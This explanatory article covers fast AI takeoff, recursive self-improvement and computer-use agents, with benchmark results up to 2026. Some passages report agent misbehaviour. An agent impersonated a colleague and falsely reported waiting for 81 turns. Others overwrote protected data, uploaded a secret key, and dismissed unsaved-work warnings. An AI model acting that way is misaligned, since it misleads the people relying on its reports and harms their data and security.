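# Fast takeoff and AI systems that can operate computers

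## What is a fast takeoff, and what does it mean for AI to operate a computer?

In debates about the future of AI, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from useful but limited to far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff would last months or a few years, while a slow one would last decades. Forecasters and AI safety researchers care about the difference because it determines how much time governments, firms and laboratories would have to notice a problem and respond.

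A *computer-use agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by operating software, either through screen, mouse and keyboard or through commands. Such agents are relevant to fast takeoff because much paid work, including AI research, is done on computers. Some forecasters argue that a system able to operate any program a person can would quickly take over much of that work and speed up the research that produces its successors.

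### What takeoff speed measures

Writers disagree about where a takeoff begins and ends. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that the classic definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do virtually every cognitive task a human can, to superintelligence, which far surpasses people. Cotra finds both terms imprecise and prefers to look at progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if in 2028 AI took over all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. On a typical fast view, AI research by AI yields vastly superhuman systems within months, and these need only months, weeks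 or days to develop technology that would have taken people centuries. On a typical slow view, the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research has to include physical industry as well, and an equally unrecognisable world arrives over years. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, just research that goes modestly faster or avoids stagnating.

Speed is separate from continuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines a discontinuity as a switch to a new mode of growth, which would appear as a step in a graph of AI capability or of its rate of improvement. A curve without a step can still be extremely steep. Guns improved continuously from weapons worse than a crossbow to the arquebus, the musket and then the rifle, even though the pace rose sharply during the industrial revolution. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity, because a fission chain reaction does not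 happen until many separate breakthroughs are in place.

A smooth takeoff may even finish sooner than an abrupt one. If weak AI speeds up research a little and better AI speeds it up more, progress accelerates well before AI matches people, and AI reaches human level earlier than it would if research sped up only after some threshold. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, argues in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that, for a given difficulty of training AGI, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for it, because earlier systems did less to help. For this reason, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects to people saying "slow" when they mean "smooth". In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper imagine a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its employees. They argue that the laboratory could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold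 and might have vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

*Capability takeoff* is fast growth in what AI systems can do, and *impact takeoff* is fast growth in their effect on the economy and society. If AI learned to do an accountant's entire job within a year, but the law still required a human accountant's signature and firms needed twenty years to rebuild their systems around the new tool, capability would have grown quickly with little change in economic output.

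For the reverse case, imagine an AI sector that makes up a thousandth of the world economy and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3%. The sector grows steadily, but it is so small at first that world growth is still only about 4% in the fifth year, before reaching about 30% in the tenth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes this pattern, in which gradual technical progress produces an abrupt change in world output. Davidson adds that the same result could occur if firms adopted advanced AI with less delay than earlier versions, so that its effects caught up with its abilities. He considers AI's impact more important than its abilities, and harder to forecast. Economic figures also come late, and dangerous capabilities could exist long before growth statistics reflected them.

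### How the idea developed

Much of the later discussion goes back to an argument by the statistician I. J. Good in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good considered a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, a forecast that the writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

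The date was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument is incomplete because Good's premises establish that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better it would be or how long each round of design would take. If every round brought a smaller gain for more effort, the intelligence explosion would peter out.

Forecasters now call the process behind Good's argument *recursive self-improvement*, meaning that AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, whether or not people still take part. This includes modest cases, such as a coding assistant that saves an AI researcher an hour a day. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes takeoff as this loop gradually getting stronger. Early systems help AI research slightly, intermediate ones help more, and systems near human level do the vast majority of the work.

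In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, described a narrower process in which an AI rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. He argued that this process would either stall quickly, as improvements failed to produce further improvements, or run away, which he called "FOOM". He thought anything in between was unlikely because it would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats this passage as the canonical statement of the discontinuous view. Yudkowsky later returned to Good's paragraph when he wrote *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats the growth rate from reinvesting intelligence as an open problem.

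His opponent in a well-known 2008 online debate was the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to come from many innovations at many firms, with no single project getting far ahead of the rest. Hanson also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took over arguing for the gradualist view.

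Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Anyone could check this against economic statistics. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because someone usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology first. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, and the shortest doubling time in the historical series that Davidson uses is 15 years.

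That series also shows how abruptly growth has changed before. Davidson divides each doubling time by the next one, so a fall from 24 years to 8 gives a ratio of 3. He calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. The largest ratio he finds since the year 1100 is 2.7, when the doubling time fell from 223 years to 83 by about 1870. By this measure, a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than the industrial revolution. The ratio may have exceeded 4 once before, around the agricultural revolution.

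Output is a poor gauge of ability if regulation or scarce equipment holds it down, so Davidson's main question concerns tasks. In the summary that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy published, he asks how many years would pass between the day when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the day when it could do the same for all of them. Each part of the question has an exact meaning:

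- A *cognitive task* is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or does with the brain. For a plumber it includes looking at the leak and choosing a plan.
- Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020.
- *Readily* means that the necessary engineering and changes to workflow would be profitable, and that organisations could finish them within a year if they made it a priority.
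- *Automate* requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace every human at the task. One brilliant system that nobody can afford to copy does not count.

Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as automated driving might account for 5%, and by 50% the transformation might already be under way. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it pays for labour, so he values the 20% starting point at about $10 trillion a year. The period he measures ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, because Davidson thinks the larger disagreement concerns the years before AI matches people.

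### How a computer-use agent works

Much of what Davidson counts as cognitive work is *remote work*, which a person can do entirely with a computer and an internet connection. To do it, an AI system must be able to act on a computer as well as answer questions. Current agents act on a computer by repeating a simple cycle. For example, a user might ask an agent to book the cheapest morning flight from Paris to Rome.

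1. A controlling program sends the instruction to the AI model, along with an observation of the computer. This may be a screenshot, or text such as the contents of a web page.
2. The model chooses one action and writes it in a fixed format, for example a click at a point 400 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 220 from the top.
3. The controlling program performs the click. The model only produces the description of the action.
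4. The program captures the new state of the screen, where a calendar has now opened, and sends it back to the model with a record of the steps so far.
5. The model chooses the next action, and the cycle continues until the model reports that the task is complete, needs something from the user (a password, or approval for a payment), or reaches a limit on time or steps.

The model doesn't need a full plan at the start because it can look at the result of each step and adjust. This lets it recover when a page loads slowly or a button has moved. But mistakes it doesn't notice carry through to later steps. If it picks the wrong date, it can do everything else correctly and still buy the wrong ticket.

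### Screen, command line and programming interface

An agent can access software in three ways. A routine office task, such as changing the delivery date on 300 orders, shows how they differ.

An agent using the screen and mouse opens an order, clicks on the date, types a new one, saves, and does this 300 times. The process is slow, and any click can miss. But screen, keyboard and mouse already work with nearly every program people use, from spreadsheets to software for designing buildings. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), an early platform for training such agents, relied on this. The agent needs no access to a program's source code and no cooperation from its maker. People know the interface too, so they can watch the agent, take over from it, or record demonstrations for it to imitate.

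A command line is a window where the user types instructions and reads the results as text. Here the agent might write a short script that changes all 300 dates at once, if the orders are in files or a database it can access. The format suits language models because they work in text. But many office programs have no useful commands, and a faulty script can spoil all 300 orders at once.

An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. The agent sends the order number and the new date in the format the API requires and gets back a confirmation or an error message. This is usually the most dependable method, and the owner can restrict what the agent may do. But an API exists only where a developer has built one, and it covers only the functions the developer chose to expose.

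The boundaries are loose, since an agent with a screen can open a command window and type in it, and an agent with a command line can write a program that moves the mouse. When forecasters speak of AI that can operate *any* software a person can, their claim depends on the screen, because it is the fallback wherever the other two are missing.

### From Universe to Operator

The goal of building one agent that can do everything on a computer is about a decade old. With Universe, OpenAI set out to train a single agent on any task a human can complete with a computer, and supplied about a thousand environments, most of them simple browser games. As in the cycle described above, the agent sent keyboard and mouse events and received the pixels of the screen, along with a reward score in some environments. The pace was very different, though. Programs kept running whether or not the agent acted,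 and its reaction time over the public internet averaged about 150 milliseconds.

After an hour of training, an agent won at a speeded-up version of the video game Pong with a score of +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people scored −11. Web pages were harder. The browser tasks, 80 at first, ranged from clicking a particular button to answering an email in a simulated inbox. Agents learned largely by trial and error, but on some tasks random clicking almost never succeeded, so the researchers started them off with human demonstrations. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to real websites, stored as offline copies so that others could repeat the tests, and its agents completed a range of tasks on them. OpenAI later replaced Universe with another library, Retro.

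The agents of that period began with no knowledge of what the words on a button meant. Models trained on large amounts of text had much less of that handicap, and their arrival revived the earlier aim. In 2022 the start-up Adept wrote that the clearest framing of general intelligence is a system that can do "anything a human ...", and it presented ACT-1, a model that worked through a Chrome extension, as its first step. According to the announcement, *ACT-1*, the model saw a specially prepared rendering of the page and clicked, typed and scrolled on the elements in it. This approach fell between reading raw pixels and using an API.

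In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature called computer use to outside developers. It gave the company's model Claude general control of a desktop by letting it read screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent for the general public that used its own web browser and handed control back to the user for steps such as logging in.

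## Why might general control of computers lead to rapid change?

Four months before Anthropic released computer use, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted where such agents would lead. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that models already had much more ability than anyone could put to use. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read any company documents or met the team.

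Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI models to gain three abilities. They would absorb a company's documents and message history, as a new employee does in the first month. They would work on a problem for much longer, producing millions of tokens (fragments of text) instead of hundreds, which he equated with months of human thought instead of a few minutes. And they would use a computer as a person does, joining video calls, sending email and working in the company's own programs. He considered computer use the most straightforward of the three. Together, these abilities would make a model a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could onboard like a new hire and leave to work alone on a large project for weeks. He found it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, but said the error bars were large and progress might stop at expert chatbots.

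Even in this account, controlling a computer is only one of the abilities an agent needs. An agent that can operate every program but loses track of its work after an hour could not do a remote worker's job. The argument that computer control leads to rapid change has five premises, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

### Premise 1: Most digital work passes through interfaces built for people, so one skill opens many jobs

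Accountants, travel agents and structural engineers use different programs, but an AI agent that can operate any on-screen program could, in principle, be used in all three jobs. Yu Su, who studies such agents at Ohio State University, writes in *Computer Use* (2025) that this skill underpins virtually every modern industry. He expects software agents to develop it before robots develop comparable skill, because software agents run on computers people already own.

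Su also provides many of the arguments against the premise. Each program has its own rules, which the agent has to work out. For example, some shops ask for an address before payment and others ask for it after. The agent also needs knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which approvals a purchase needs. Amazon's cloud platform has hundreds of services, and professionals typically train for months to earn a certificate in using it. Su thinks it implausible that a single model could capture all of this.

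People start out ignorant of these things too, and they learn on the job from documents, colleagues and failed attempts. But this answer works only if agents can learn in the same way, and in 2025 Su described continual learning from experience as notably missing. General computer control therefore gives an agent access to many jobs without teaching it how to do them.

### Premise 2: An agent that uses those interfaces needs little custom integration

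Suppose an insurer handles claims in three old programs that don't exchange data. To automate the work by older methods, the insurer has to connect the programs, convert its records and rewrite its procedures. An agent with a login could use the three programs as the staff do.

Aschenbrenner argues that systems weaker than the drop-in worker need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work on workflows and infrastructure, before a firm gets much value from them. If that work takes three years and the drop-in worker arrives after two, many firms will switch to it before they benefit from the weaker systems. The gains from several generations of AI would then arrive almost together. Situational Awareness calls this a "sonic boom" and predicts that the jump in economic value will be "somewhat discontinuous".

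But software is only one reason integration is slow. The insurer must also decide what the agent may see, who checks its work and who answers for its mistakes. Some obstacles have little to do with AI. A manager whose career depends on nobody examining certain data will obstruct a human analyst just as much as an AI agent. Steam power and the internet were very valuable, but they still took a long time to have their full effect.

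In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects digital workers to spread far faster than earlier technologies because they could drop into existing jobs. Firms already know how to give a remote employee a login, a manager and a task. Other defenders of the premise reply that slow firms don't matter much, because an AI developer can put its own agents to work on research even if other firms are slow to adopt them. That reply drops the claim that automation will be fast across the economy and relies only on automating research. Aschenbrenner's claim is plausible as a comparison between stronger and weaker systems, but adoption data is needed to determine how much delay would remain even for the stronger ones.

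### Premise 3: Developers can copy a trained agent as far as computing power allows

Once an agent is trained, its developer can run more copies on the chips used to train it, whereas each new human engineer takes about as long to train as the last. In a talk at Anthropic in 2023, Davidson gave a toy calculation in which the hardware used to train AGI could then run 40 million forward passes (runs of an input through the model) per second. Even if the system needed a thousand passes to match one second of an expert's work, that hardware would do the work of 40,000 experts at once. By comparison, Davidson estimated that hundreds of people were then advancing the leading systems. *Situational Awareness Summarized* reports Aschenbrenner's estimate of as many as 100 million human-equivalent workers after a few more years of growth in computing power.

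These numbers depend heavily on how much computing power an hour of work takes. The first agents able to do all remote work might be no better than a human brain at turning computing power into economic value. Replacing all remote workers would then take a vast number of chips, and firms would have to compete for them.

The number of agents could grow quickly even if chips were scarce. Firms would first use agents where an hour of work is worth most, and the profits would pay for more chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, and better algorithms have more than tripled each year the number of models that a given set of chips can run. If both trends continued, the number of agents could grow about sixfold a year. This premise is the hardest of the five to dispute, partly because it already takes the scarcity into account.

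### Premise 4: AI research is itself computer work, so the same skill speeds up AI progress

AI researchers write code, launch training runs, read the results and plan the next experiment, all on a computer. If agents can do this work, their developer can use them for its own research without first persuading customers to adopt them. Aschenbrenner thinks automating this one occupation is enough to cause rapid change, and that millions of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

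AI could speed up AI research without full control of computers. Research code is mostly text, and an agent can write and run it from a command line without using the software an accountant uses. This speedup could therefore come before AI broadly automates office work. 80,000 Hours describes such a case, in which AI remains far from doing most jobs but is especially good at coding and AI research.

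Research also requires experiments, which need chips and time. Davidson considers this the strongest objection to a sudden acceleration. He reports that economists tend to expect such bottlenecks, and that on an extreme version of their view, extra thinking could make progress at most two or three times faster. He answers that agents could save much of the computing time by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it once the result is clear, and studying each result more closely. Improvements such as better prompts and tools often require no new training run.

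Training runs take months, but developers can shorten them too. In Davidson's example, agents have found improvements that make training 10,000 times more efficient, so a developer could cut the next run from three months to one and still keep an improvement of about 3,333 times. Davidson considers none of the bottlenecks decisive, but he thinks nobody knows how research responds when thinking suddenly becomes abundant and everything else stays scarce. Whether the acceleration would sustain itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

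### Premise 5: Agents at work yield data and environments for further training

*Computer Use* argues that developers have nearly exhausted the public text on the internet, and that this text mostly records finished products. A published paper, for example, leaves out the failed experiments and abandoned hypotheses. An agent doing the work produces a record of what was on the screen, what it did and whether the attempt succeeded. Developers can train the next model on these records or rebuild the software as a practice environment. Better agents would then get more work, which would yield more data.

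Su asks whether skills learned in practice environments carry over to real software that differs from them. Sceptics also point out that developers are working hard to teach models one skill at a time, which would be an odd use of money if general ability were about to arrive. If every new program needs its own training environment, premise 1 is also weaker, because learning one skill would no longer let a model do many jobs.

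The loop can start without perfect transfer, however. Su suggests beginning with tedious, low-risk tasks, where an unreliable agent is already useful, and using the early returns to support longer-term research. This puts the premise in tension with Aschenbrenner's sonic boom. If weaker agents are too much trouble for firms to adopt, they won't produce much data from real work. But if firms adopt them widely, some of the economic effect will arrive before the drop-in worker does.

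### How steady improvement could look sudden

Another reason to expect abrupt change is that a small improvement in reliability per step can greatly increase an agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent must get every step right, and errors on different steps are independent. With 99% success per step, the chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% success per step, it is about 90%.

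| Success per step | 10-step task | 100-step task | 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's success rate per step rose from 99% to 99.9%, the change would be barely noticeable on individual steps, but it would make the agent usable for a firm that requires 90% success on 100-step tasks. The per-step rate needed depends on the length of the task. Agents would reach 90% success earlier on ten-step tasks and later on 1,000-step tasks, so total output would grow more smoothly than success on any one task, unless much of the valuable work happens to be of similar length.

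*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same reasoning to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ord proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute that a task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

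Under this model, an agent's time horizon at 99% success is only about one-seventieth of its horizon at 50%. METR estimated in early 2025 that horizons doubled every seven months. At that pace, agents would reach 99% success on a given task about four years after reaching 50%. If horizons doubled every four months, the gap would be about two years. For work where mistakes are expensive, agents could be impressive but unreliable for a long time.

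### Errors that agents repair, and errors that persist

Real errors are not independent. Agents can notice and fix mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the calculation implies. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) describes an agent that had to resend the latest text message to a contact. It first pressed and held an item in the list of conversations, which was the wrong place. It then opened the conversation and pressed and held there, which also failed, so it retyped the message and sent it. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), command-line agents made and then repaired an error in 39% to 44% of their successful runs on 36 tasks.

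*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) models how repairing errors affects an agent's reliability. At each step, a run with no uncorrected error has a 3% chance of acquiring one, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible. Without repair, only about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without irreversible failure. If the agent has a 25% chance at each step of fixing an uncorrected error, about 60% do. These values are illustrative, but they show that an agent could become much more useful by getting better at noticing its mistakes, even if it made just as many.

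Other errors persist and cause more errors. Wang and colleagues describe a test where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Across 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, they found that evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure in 72% of cases, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so the figures don't show how often agents catch their mistakes overall.

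An agent also reads the record of its own earlier steps, and errors there can mislead it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that something like this happened in roughly 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, but cautions that judging individual steps is subjective.

Agents seem more likely to fix an error when something draws attention to it. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered when the program rejected an action, but they overlooked details when no error message appeared. In office work, software usually warns about a missing field in a form, but an invoice with the wrong amount may go through unnoticed.

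Tasks also differ in difficulty, even when they take people the same time. Under Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, an agent's 80% time horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter. By 2026 Ord had concluded instead that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the success curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curves even if the failure rate within each task were constant or rising.

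Repeated attempts are more informative. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A given model evidently fails some tasks nearly every time. This also qualifies premise 3, since a thousand copies of an agent may all fail at the same tasks.

### Would weaker systems change the economy first?

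Christiano argues that change will be gradual because a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an impact. Before any agent can do every remote job, there should be agents that can do many of those jobs with some supervision, and firms should be willing to pay for them. An agent that can do every remote job would then arrive in an economy that AI had already transformed.

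Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception. He thinks the best argument against his view is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but can't build a technological civilisation, so a slightly worse AI might also be nearly useless. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers try to make every version of an AI system useful.

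Aschenbrenner's claim about integration is an objection to the second part of Christiano's argument. A system nearly as capable as its successor may still have little impact if firms can't put it to use before the successor arrives. Christiano answers that deployment should also get easier gradually, so an almost-general worker should need only a little more integration than a general one. The two forecasts therefore differ most if integration suddenly becomes easy at some level of ability, for example when an agent can learn a company's procedures without help.

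Continuous progress could still produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. A comment published with *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, describes an economy in which AI can substitute for people and AI output triples every year. When AI output equals human output, one more year raises the total from two units to four, which is the first one-year doubling. The total had grown from about one unit to two over the previous four years, so a four-year doubling came first and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only half as much as people, before the economy had doubled over four years. The commenter raises their probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%.

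Another objection is that the human worker may be the wrong model for useful AI. Employers divide work into jobs partly because a person has one body, a limited working day and a particular training, and software does not need that division. The insurer in the earlier example might do better with a system that reads every incoming claim at once than with a digital employee clicking through three old programs. If software makers also add APIs for agents, the ability to operate a screen becomes less important. AI could then transform a business without a drop-in remote worker, but redesigning the business would require the integration work that such a worker was supposed to avoid.

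Specialised systems may also bring rapid change before general ones do. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, changed a field of biology without being able to do a biologist's whole job. Developers can already pay to run some models more than ten times faster than usual. Where speed is valuable, as it may be in AI research, they have reason to deploy fast, expensive systems long before cheap agents can do all remote work. By the time a general remote worker exists, AI may already far exceed people in a few sectors. How much faster those sectors could advance than others depends on what they need from the rest of the economy, since a faster chip designer still has to wait for a factory to make the chips.

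## How well can AI systems operate computers, and how fast are they improving?

To do every remote job, an agent would have to work in unfamiliar software for hours without losing track of the task. Researchers measure progress towards this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the results. Agents score much lower on longer tasks. In mid-2026, the best agent completed more than four-fifths of a set of tasks that each typically take people about two minutes, but about a fifth of a set of tasks that each typically take an hour and a half.

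### Short desktop tasks

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld (2024). It gives an agent a working desktop with ordinary programs such as a web browser, an office suite and an image editor. The agent tries to carry out an instruction, and a script then checks the final state of the files and programs and marks the task as a pass or a fail. Few tasks involve more than two programs.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people scored about 73% on OSWorld, with a median time of about 112 seconds per task, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version with improved tasks and scoring, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). That is higher than the human score, but the comparison is loose because the people attempted the original version.

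### Workflows that take hours

The research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators thought the 83.5% overstated what agents can do, so they built a harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the reimbursement rules in a PDF, finds the amounts on messy receipts, matches them against email and bank records, and enters everything in an old web portal. The instruction leaves out some of the employee's details, so the agent has to find them in an earlier report. A new email that changes the task can arrive while the agent works. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, and a simulated user answers if the agent asks.

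A pass-or-fail score gives little information about such long tasks, so *OSWorld 2.0* reports two scores. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, such as whether the right amount is in the right field. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint that the agent's final result satisfies, while full completion requires all of them.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
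|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | about $195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | about $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | about $50 |

The last column shows the cost per attempt divided by the rate of full completion. It leaves out the cost of checking which attempts succeeded, which could be the larger expense for a real user.

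The gap between the two scores is wide, but it would be far wider if agents passed or failed each checkpoint independently. An agent with a 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would then almost never pass all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 completed a fifth of the tasks, so it must get some workflows entirely right and fail much of the rest. Extra computing has a limited effect on partial scores. Claude Opus 4.8 produced six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5 and finished noticeably more tasks, but its partial credit was only about five points higher.

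AI systems complete a smaller share of tasks as the tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longer ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, so the closest earlier figure is 54.8%, not 20.6%. The two partial scores aren't comparable, though, because OpenAI used an August version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access, whereas XLANG Lab ran all 108 tasks in the June version. Under OpenAI's setup, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%. Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulation, compared with about 75 for Sol. OpenAI didn't report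 a full-completion score, so we can't tell how many more workflows agents can now finish. OpenAI also notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading when it tested Claude Fable 5.1, so "OSWorld 2.0" scores now come from at least three versions of the test.

### What goes wrong in long tasks

The agents in OSWorld 2.0 could mostly click the right button and write working code, but they tended to fail because they lost track of something. In a purchase-order task, messages in the team chat changed the budget and the approval rules while the agent was working. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one colleague's approval.

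*OSWorld 2.0* describes several other recurring failures:

- Agents dropped requirements that the instruction had stated, such as a file format or a naming rule.
- They guessed when information was missing, or submitted an incomplete form, when they could have asked the user.
- They clicked where something used to be. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up kept moving, and by the time the agent had chosen where to click, the close button was somewhere else.
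- They submitted work without checking it. In an engineering task, the agent read the drawing and built a plausible bracket with the wrong dimensions.

Agents spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing errors. Training agents to do more of this could bring large gains on long tasks.

The agents also often worked outside the visible interface. Code, programming interfaces and files made up 78% of GPT-5.5's activity, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the visible interface. Across the two models, the agents at least partly bypassed the interface a user would see in about a third of tasks. This can be efficient, but it can also do damage. One agent uploaded a project with a secret access key still in it, and another repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about unsaved documents. A benchmark that checks only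 the final result can miss such damage, so OSWorld 2.0 has separate safety checks for some tasks.

Most of the tasks came from a small team of trained annotators who learned each field from tutorials and documentation, and only a few came from working professionals. The results therefore measure how well agents use realistic office software, which is somewhat different from how well they would do a particular job.

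### Performance on different platforms

An agent that can operate computers in general must also handle different kinds of device. In November 2026, *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks, with 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that require a desktop and an Android phone together. The human testers had basic software skills and hadn't seen the tasks before.

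| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |

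People did about equally well across platforms, but the agents' results varied widely. All three leading models beat people on Linux, and at least one beat them on the web and on Android. On macOS and iOS, the best model trailed people by more than 25 points.

OS-Omni doesn't establish what causes the gap. One possible cause is training, since developers can cheaply run thousands of Linux machines as practice environments, whereas macOS and iOS tasks require Apple hardware. If so, the gap may close as soon as developers pay for that hardware, but it would also mean that skill on one system only partly transfers to another. The argument for rapid change depends on such transfer because it assumes that one general skill opens many jobs. The cause could also be the controls themselves, such as the spinning date wheels on a phone.

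Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest average score, but its lead depends on how the tasks are weighted. The average gives the group of 12 desktop-and-phone tasks as much weight as each group of 48. GPT-6 Astra solved one more task in total, 201 to Claude Opus 5.5's 200. Among the other six models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average, 30.4%, and the two smallest models solved almost no tasks.

OS-Omni tests breadth more than length. Its tasks take people about 200 seconds on average, which is less than twice as long as OSWorld's tasks and far shorter than OSWorld 2.0's, which take an hour and a half. An agent that scores 68.5% on OS-Omni could therefore complete a much smaller share of long workflows. Even in these short tasks, agents lost track of their own actions. One submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another.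 The test setup may be partly responsible, because by default the agent received only the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. A product with better memory might avoid some of these errors.

### Mistakes in the scoring

Benchmark scores can be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases, the agent had completed the task in a way that the checking script didn't recognise. In the rest, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for instance, required the agent to report the battery level of a simulated computer with no battery.

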